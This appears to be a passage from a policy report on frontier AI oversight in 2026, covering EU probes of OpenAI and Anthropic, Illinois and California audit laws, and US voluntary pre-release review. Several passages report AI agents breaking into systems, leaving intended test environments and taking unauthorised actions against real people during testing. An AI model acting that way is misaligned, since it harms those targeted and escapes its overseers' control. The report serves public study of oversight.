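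Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A duty to report is of limited use if the company hasn't noticed the incident, as happened at Anthropic in April.

KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that the Commission received answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. Two days later, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently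 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) still described the investigations as possible.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI and Anthropic could respond to any case by arguing that the break-ins happened during tests and fall outside the law. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The companies' argument would be weaker still for any model already on sale in Europe when the test took place.

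### What the public cannot see

Developers can tell the AI Office things they would never publish, such as how someone might steal a model's weights or which safeguards failed in testing. Unlike a reader of a system card, the Office can ask follow-up questions, compare answers from about ten companies, and test a model when an answer seems doubtful.

The public, however, has not seen the questions, the guidance on outside evaluation or the replies. For six weeks the Commission would not name any recipient. The Code asks signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so European readers often depend on what companies publish voluntarily or under California law. If the AI Office accepts a company's idea of "acceptable" risk in a private meeting, outsiders may never find out. The replies may contain real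 secrets, but publishing the questions and the guidance seems unlikely to do harm.

The choice of recipients depended partly on private conversations. Virkkunen said that some developers received no security request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them (Nemko Digital). According to Mondaq, the copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. If so, a company that published no summary may have avoided a copyright request by taking part in the talks.

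Outsiders can prompt action in a few ways. Anyone can use the AI Office's online complaint tool, but it covers only AI systems. A business that builds on a general-purpose model can complain about the model's developer through a separate channel. If its complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear its views before closing them. A watchdog group such as the Midas Project has no such right unless it also builds on the model. A developer's staff can use a whistleblower tool.

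### Early fines or more dialogue

Shortly before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups sent the Commission a letter urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime's credibility depended on imposing penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted regulators to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, and not to neglect biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible warning.

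The European Commission calls technical dialogue with companies "a first tool of choice" and said before August that it would, if anything, do more of it. Dialogue has advantages for a regulator that is still learning. Engineers may be more open in a meeting than lawyers are in a formal reply, and the AI Office can get a safeguard fixed without years of litigation. The office also has few staff. A Commission official told Soares that 34 of its 145 employees worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget.

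Dialogue works less well if companies doubt that enforcement will follow. Leading developers, for example, had still published no summaries of their training data seven months after the duty to do so began, when the Commission couldn't yet fine them. Christoph points to the EU's law on large online platforms, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. None of the early cases produced a fine in the first year, but in his view they made other platforms take the law more seriously. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic might have a similar effect long before any penalty.

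American pressure makes the choice harder. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a competition law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". The AI Office still questioned American companies within weeks of the threat. But if the Commission puts off a decision until January, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it is being careful about the evidence or trying to avoid American retaliation.

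The Commission could make early penalties easier to defend by fining companies that ignore a request, give a false answer or never publish a required summary. Fining a developer for accepting too much risk would be much harder to defend, because the Commission would have to persuade the Court of Justice of its own reading of words such as "adequate".

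## Independent audits in Illinois and California

The European Commission has about 70 people to question AI developers on safety and compliance and to judge their answers. Illinois and California plan to rely more on private auditors, who would examine a company from the inside and report what they find. From 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. California regulates AI auditors but doesn't yet require developers to use them.

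A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with published accounting standards. An auditor of a frontier developer has no such standards, but can still establish facts, such as whether a safety filter was running on the day a model came out, and check whether the developer followed its own framework. Competent auditors might differ in their opinions on whether the framework is good enough, and neither state clearly asks for that opinion.

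### Illinois requires an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to regulate large AI developers in this way, and the first to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It uses the same thresholds as California's SB 53, so it leaves out the same smaller models.

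The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer if that is later. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework, published its transparency reports, sent the state its summaries of internal risk, and avoided false statements about catastrophic risk. The audit report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed.

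The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the act. It may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact material only for specific reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. The act's text gives officials only the redacted version, even if they ask for more, although a summary in the National Law Review describes the state as receiving full reports. The act also exempts any unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected the state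 to receive some.

The act's independence rules bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bar the developer from making payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm the next year. The act has no waiting period for people who move between the two companies.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations. Only the attorney general can sue. The Illinois law has no similar penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

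### California regulates the auditors

A draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to the State Assembly committee's analysis. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that deal with the auditors instead.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws. The text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". That qualification could excuse auditors of frontier AI from much of the requirement.

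California's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not review their own work or take on a client if another interest would be likely to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at the client in the matter under audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from accepting a job with the client for a year after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit.

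SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above the register. The state will designate auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they show expertise in assessing AI risks. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, which the state considers alongside the applicant's qualifications. An IVO can charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the findings.

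| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year if it is a large frontier developer | No | No |
| Main dates | Audits from January 2028 | Register due by December 2027; unregistered audits unlawful from January 2029 | Criteria for IVOs due by May 2027 |
| Who receives the audit report? | The developer, then the public and the state in redacted form | The developer | The law doesn't say; IVOs report yearly to the state on their own methods and funding |
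| What can follow a violation? | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for the developer | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general, for the auditor | Suspension or loss of IVO status |

Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom signed on 18 September, brought forward the deadlines for the register and the criteria by about a year. The laws had set them for January 2029 and January 2028, and Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives the new dates. The order did not change the date on which unregistered audits become unlawful.

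The order also asked experts whether California should go further, such as by placing auditors inside the companies' laboratories. Their recommendations, published on 18 November, would bring California's rules closer to those of Illinois and in some respects go beyond them. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and that companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. All of these changes need new legislation. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex in September that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

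OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the September laws (Ya Libnan, *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus*, 2026). The companies gave up little by supporting them, since neither law requires them to hire anyone.

### What a fuller audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed proposal so far. It recommends that auditors verify what a company says about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Illinois has adopted the first of these tasks and part of the second.

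The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Auditors would look at the whole company, including its computing hardware, its internal use of AI and how its managers make safety decisions.

That breadth matters in cases like Anthropic's, where biological-weapons filters were not running on its contractor platforms. An evaluator who tested only the public product would have found the filters working, but an auditor who asked for a list of every place the model ran might have found the gap, provided the list was complete.

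Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. For example, an auditor might have to trust a developer's claim that its filter checks every conversation with its most capable model.

At the first level, the auditor might try to get past the filter by using the product, and read technical documents that the company selected. The auditor's conclusion would mainly cover that one system and would rely heavily on the company's own statements. Brundage and colleagues regard this level as the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI.

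At the second level, auditors need more non-public information and examine more of the company. They might inspect the software that routes conversations to the filter, examine internal records, and interview the engineers who can switch it off. Brundage and colleagues think the leading developers should reach this level soon.

At the third and fourth levels, the auditor would take progressively less on trust. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, including, in this example, forged records or a hidden copy of the model running without the filter. Nobody can yet audit at either level, and Brundage and colleagues want companies and governments to fund research into how to do it.

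Access therefore increases with the level, and can extend to the model's internal workings, its training, how the company allocates computing power, and governance records. To protect secrets, part of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might summarise material that the company can't safely show to outsiders.

The public would see a standard report, redacted where necessary, with the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasons for them. Directors, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full version. For the filter, the auditor might state in the public version that the claim held for the company's public products on a certain date, at the second assurance level, and that contractors' platforms were not examined. A customer could use that conclusion without seeing any code, but would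 be trusting the auditor instead of the developer, so the arrangement depends on the auditor's competence and independence.

The conclusion would also state the conditions it depended on and lapse automatically if they no longer held. Illinois requires an audit only once a year. An audit of Anthropic completed in June 2026 could have covered Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.2, which came out five months later. Brundage and colleagues would add reviews after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring of the parts that change fastest.

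The proposal has more than 40 authors, some of whom work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research that already test models for developers. These organisations would probably win business if audits became compulsory, which is a reason to examine the case for audits carefully. However, few people without experience of testing models could have written the proposal.

### A framework followed to the letter

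Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards if a model solves 90% of a set of hacking exercises. A new model solves 85%, and the developer releases it without the extra safeguards. The auditor confirms the score and finds that the developer followed every step of its framework. But the auditor thinks a model that solves 60% is already dangerous.

In Illinois, the auditor would have to report that the developer had substantially complied. The act calls for recommendations only where there has been a material deviation, and only on how to ensure compliance. It doesn't require the auditor to assess whether 90% was a sensible threshold. The auditor could still say that it wasn't, because the act lists what a report must include but doesn't forbid anything else. The developer would then have to publish the criticism and send it to the state, unless it had a permitted reason to redact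 it. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason. However, the developer could try to prevent such criticism by hiring the auditor for a narrower job.

The Illinois attorney general couldn't penalise the developer for the threshold itself, because the act sets no minimum. But if the developer had told the public that its threshold kept catastrophic risk low, the auditor could ask whether that statement was misleading, although Illinois has the same good-faith exemption as California.

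In California the developer might never have hired an auditor. If it did, AB 1405 would require the auditor to describe the limits of the audit and, where appropriate, suggest remedies for any deficiencies. An auditor hired to assess the threshold could call the threshold a deficiency, but one hired only to check compliance would have to report that the developer had followed its own rules. Either way, the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the developer, which has no duty to share it.

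An IVO seems better suited to question the threshold, since the state would have designated it for its expertise in assessing risk. But its annual report to the legislature covers its standards, methods and funding, and doesn't have to include what it found at any company, so the state might not learn of a dangerous threshold even if the IVO found one.

Under the proposal from Brundage and colleagues, the auditor would compare the threshold with the industry's best practice and report the result. This would help if a competitor used 60%, but if every company used 90%, the auditor would again have only its own judgement to rely on.

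### When the developer pays

An auditor who depends on a developer for future work has a reason not to offend it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The cost of the work adds to the problem. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI paid for.

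Financial auditing has had this problem for much longer. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and made lead partners rotate after five years. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors, but companies still pay for their own audits.

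One famous failure doesn't show that payment usually corrupts auditors. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between what audit firms earned from other services and their willingness to warn that a client might fail. It suggested that fear of lawsuits and lost reputation kept auditors honest. Those pressures would probably be weaker in frontier AI. An auditor might have only three or four possible clients, so losing one would hurt more. A badly chosen safety threshold may also cause no visible harm for years, whereas investors eventually find out when a company runs out of money.

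The best evidence that it matters how auditors are chosen and paid comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the source of payment alone.

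California's experts have similarly suggested that state officials consider assigning auditors to companies. They also want the state to license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. Brundage and colleagues propose a national body, modelled on the accounting board, that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. These measures look better than only banning payment by results, which would still let the developer choose a lenient auditor. They would work best for factual claims that a second auditor can recheck. The auditors in Gujarat measured emissions against a legal limit, but no such limit exists for a model's skill at hacking.

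### Too few auditors and too many rulebooks

Auditing a frontier developer takes people who understand AI evaluation, computer security, biology and corporate governance. Even METR could not cover all of these fields when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. If audits become mandatory before there are enough qualified auditors, people who can check that a form exists but not whether it makes sense could end up writing the reports.

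Illinois defines auditor competence loosely, requiring an auditor to have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. California goes further by requiring the audit team as a whole to have the necessary knowledge. But it treats licensed accountants as meeting this requirement if they follow their profession's rules, which require competence but were not written for frontier AI.

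Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract the parts they can't do. They also suggest accrediting people in particular specialities. Illinois has until 2028, which gives firms some time to recruit. Waiting for enough auditors before requiring any audits could take much longer, because few firms will train people to do audits that nobody has to buy.

State rules may also diverge. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has raised this objection, and Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. A Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, which is very different from an annual check on compliance. Anthropic has backed the bill, while OpenAI has supported a narrower version.

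So far the laws for developers have more in common than the objection suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and structure used in California and New York. Illinois would also let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal rule with its own audit requirement, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits nationally. California's SB 813 directs officials to accept existing audits that meet the state's requirements. A company could perhaps use one thorough audit in several states. The greater danger may be that states call very different amounts of work an "audit" and customers treat the results as equal. A common scale of assurance levels would reduce that danger even if the laws stayed different.

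### Audits in court

An audit might protect a developer from lawsuits without making its models any safer. Earlier drafts of SB 813, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given developers more protection than the final law does. The first made certification by a private body a complete defence to a claim for injury or property damage. A later draft replaced this with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. The final law makes an audit carried out under one of its standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a claim.

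The difference could decide a case like the one above. If the model with the 85% score helped someone attack a hospital, the developer could have ended the hospital's claim under the first draft by producing its certificate. Under the second, the hospital would have had to prove that the developer was careless despite the certificate. Under the final law, the court can consider the audit with the other evidence, including whether the auditor looked at the threshold.

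The law firm briefing on Mondaq nevertheless advises companies that an audit may give them some protection. That is probably right, since a developer that invited an outside check looks more careful than one that didn't. But an audit is weak evidence of care when it checks compliance with rules the developer wrote.

An audit can also help the plaintiff. If the auditor had warned that the 90% threshold was too high and the developer had ignored the warning, the hospital's lawyers would want to show the report to the court. This makes warnings harder to ignore, but it also gives developers a reason not to ask auditors about adequacy. A law could prevent that by requiring every audit to cover adequacy.

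### Who should judge adequacy

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has instead proposed that government examine adequacy itself. Private auditors could still establish the facts. In the hacking example, an auditor would confirm that the model scored 85% and that the testers had done their best to draw out its abilities. Officials would then decide whether 90% was an acceptable threshold.

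Having the government set the threshold is appealing because deciding how much risk other people must bear isn't a purely technical choice, and voters can remove a government that chooses badly. Officials could also apply one threshold to every company, while private auditors might each prefer a different one. The recommendation that California set baseline standards rests on similar reasoning.

Government would need expertise and access to do this well. In November New York launched a state-run programme in which more than 80 scientists will help test advanced AI, using the state's own computing centre. That is a lot of people for this field, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that they can study only what companies disclose publicly. In Illinois, auditors will be able to read confidential records, but officials will receive redacted reports. To judge whether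 a framework is adequate, Illinois officials would need a right to the full report, staff who could understand it, and the power to reject the framework if it was too weak.

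## Voluntary federal review before release in the United States

Federal officials can already test some frontier models themselves before release, whereas Illinois officials will have to judge developers from redacted audit reports. President Trump ordered agencies in June 2026 to design the federal review and made it voluntary, but the White House decided not to publish its rules. In September, he and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord that relies on auditors and company boards. Congress had not enacted any of the proposed binding alternatives by early December.

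### The order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as models that led an otherwise deregulatory administration to get involved. Trump planned to sign an order in May but held off because he worried it would weaken America's lead over China. The earlier version gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), and the final one cut this to 30.

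Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create a classified benchmark for testing a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. If a developer gave the government 30 days and its partners another 30, it would release the model to the public 60 days after government access began.

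The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside the review.

The order disclaims any power to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* explains that the government has no veto and developers still control when they release their models. Trump had little choice because, as an analysis in Just Security points out, a compulsory scheme would have needed a statute, and the order doesn't invoke one. But the order leaves intact the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic.

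### The agency that tests the models

The government was already testing models before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It looks for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, which is more than the order's benchmark covers. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to give the center access to their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024 and renegotiated them. By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations.

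Developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. A model with its safeguards in place might refuse to write an attack, and the testers would learn little about whether it could. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The agreements are voluntary, and the center has no permanent basis in law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for telling the public about the tests. The center nevertheless published some of its findings until the administration reportedly told it to stop, days after Trump signed the order (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). Some findings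 still reach the public through developers' system cards, as they did with GPT-5.3-Codex, but the developer decides what to include.

The center is also small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job in April within days of starting, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent leader since. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics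 fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others hope it will bring the center more influence and money.

The center still publishes general guidance. In October, it joined the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes them as the first government effort of this kind. Under the guidance, developers should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often and be able to cut an agent off quickly. Although the practices are voluntary, an auditor or a court could compare a developer's conduct with them.

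### What is known of the framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). The next day, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covered.

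The best account of the review's terms comes from unnamed sources cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). They say the review covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said the government had not clearly defined either condition. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, and companies should submit models as close to ready for launch as possible.

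A nearly finished model gives testers a more accurate picture of what the public will get. But if they find a serious problem on day 25, the developer must either delay an expensive launch or go ahead with a hurried fix. Testing earlier versions as well would give the developer more time.

The framework reportedly also requires the government to keep submitted models in high-security environments, log access in detail and limit access by the developer's employees. If these rules stop the developer from using the model internally during the review, they would be an unusually strong control on the danger of internal use, which California's law addresses mainly through confidential summaries.

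Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt from the review. The exemption includes Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which Nolan describes as the ones that worry Washington most. Officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the review to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Even with that extension, it isn't clear how a voluntary American review would cover Chinese developers.

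### Who can question whom

Developers can tell the government much more than they publish in a system card. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about training data, model architecture and the results of adversarial tests. But Bovens's definition of accountability also requires the government to judge the answers and the developer to face possible consequences. The order provides for almost none of this, although the government has found other ways to impose consequences.

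| Question | Under the June order | What outsiders know of the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who may question the developer? | Federal agencies, if the developer takes part | Officials from several agencies share the review |
| Does the developer know the threshold? | The government shares its assessments "as appropriate" | Participating companies receive details, but important terms are reportedly undefined |
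| Can the government refuse a release? | The order gives it no such power | It has removed one company's models by other means and asked another company to limit a launch |
| Can anyone check that the government acted fairly? | The order creates no rights that a court could enforce | The White House has published neither the framework nor the criteria for choosing trusted partners |

The missing check on the government could seriously affect a developer. For example, two companies might submit models with the same score. Officials could clear one in ten days but keep the other for thirty, then ask its developer to release it only to selected customers. The second company might not know that its rival was treated better, and the order gives it no right to appeal.

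Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this. The Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk in March 2026 after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the company was in court with the government when the review began. Even if officials treat Anthropic's models like other developers' models, they cannot show this while the criteria and results are secret.

De Mooy proposes that the government publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, allow release by default when the review time runs out, give written reasons for any restriction, and let the developer appeal to another authority. The government would also publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. De Mooy also wants published criteria for choosing trusted partners, because about 100 organisations had early access in August and nobody outside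 the process knew why. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors can fix its software first and may also gain a commercial advantage.

### Is participation really voluntary?

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted nineteen days. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. It told customers that it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

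*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion and calls the June order a de facto involuntary system of preapproval.

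Both episodes took place before the framework existed, so they can't show how officials run it. They also don't prove that OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic, though it would have been odd for the company to ignore it. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But even without proof of a threat, the legal right to decline a review is of little use to a developer that knows the government can shut down a major product and can't predict what would make the government do so again.

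Calling the framework "licensing" is nevertheless generous, because an applicant for an ordinary licence knows which conditions to meet and can usually challenge a refusal. WilmerHale adds that the government could make parts of the framework harder to avoid by writing them into its purchasing rules and contracts.

The Congressional Research Service warns that voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. A company with little government business and no fear of export controls might reasonably stay out.

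### Reasons for secrecy, and the British alternative

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If developers knew the exact tests, they could train a model to score just below the threshold without making it safer. Hostile states might also learn from the tests which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous. Developers won't hand over an unreleased model unless they trust the government to protect it. The order provides for confidentiality and protection of intellectual property.

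Those reasons don't justify withholding the framework, which the order did not classify. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". De Mooy points to export controls as a precedent. For decades the government has published thresholds such as encryption key length while keeping its assessment methods secret. A company could therefore tell whether the rules applied to it without learning how the government would test its product. Hacking ability is harder to state in one number than key length, but officials could at least describe the abilities that concern them.

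The UK's AI Security Institute publishes some of its test results. In August 2026 it disclosed that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during testing. It acknowledged that it had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, and that it did not fully understand why they had left the intended test environment. The disclosure allowed outsiders to criticise the institute as well as the developers.

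The British approach is also limited, because the institute chooses what to publish and has no power to stop a release. But its reports have given other researchers findings to dispute. For example, the institute and Anthropic disagreed over why newer Claude models behave better. Since June, Americans have had to rely on companies and leaks for comparable findings from their own government.

### The September accord

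On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed a one-page accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Unlike the June order, it concerns how companies check themselves. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) sets out its four measures:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment;
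- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The controls must address cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. These requirements are broader than the June order's benchmark and cover training as well as release.

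The accord also marked a change in the administration's attitude to outside evaluators. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that officials had distrusted the best-qualified groups because of their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry that AI could cause human extinction. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

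The accord does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 the companies would have minimum standards for their internal controls, and would "aim" for the board committees to meet to review compliance.

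On that timetable, the auditors could start work a month before the companies agree on minimum standards for the controls. The companies stressed the need for auditing standards and will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). They would be writing the standards used to judge them, as they do with their safety frameworks.

A signatory that departs from the accord faces no penalty. Trump called the document "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In early November the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. The December dates at least make some failures easy to spot, so if a company has named no auditor by January,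 reporters and officials can ask why.

A poor audit result would be harder to spot. An auditor who found that a company's monitoring had missed an AI agent's break-in would report it to the board committee, which is supposed to have the problem fixed. If the committee did nothing, the accord wouldn't require anyone to tell the government or the public. A company that lied publicly about its controls could still face a claim under other laws that it had misled customers or investors.

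Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. The accord itself says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### Binding duties and state laws

A federal law could replace these arrangements, but it could also preempt, or override, the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The administration has wanted a single national approach and issued an order against state AI regulation in December 2025. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026).

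Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan discussion draft, released the same week as the June order, that would create a federal framework and temporarily preempt some state AI laws. It appears to be the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which De Mooy says would require transparency, independent audits and security testing. The draft uses California's computing threshold, so it would clearly define which models it covers but would probably miss the same smaller models.

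The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan House bill, would put oversight in a civilian agency and require independent audits. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, argued that AI governance belongs where people can see and question it, "not buried inside the national security apparatus". A change to the bill would let stricter state laws survive, making federal law a minimum. A state could, for example, keep a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Companies would still have to follow several sets of rules, which is the main argument for full preemption, but states could continue to try stricter requirements, and a weak federal law would do less damage.

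A Senate draft would go further by imposing a duty of care on developers and giving the government power to block releases. Neither it nor the FRONTIER Act had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

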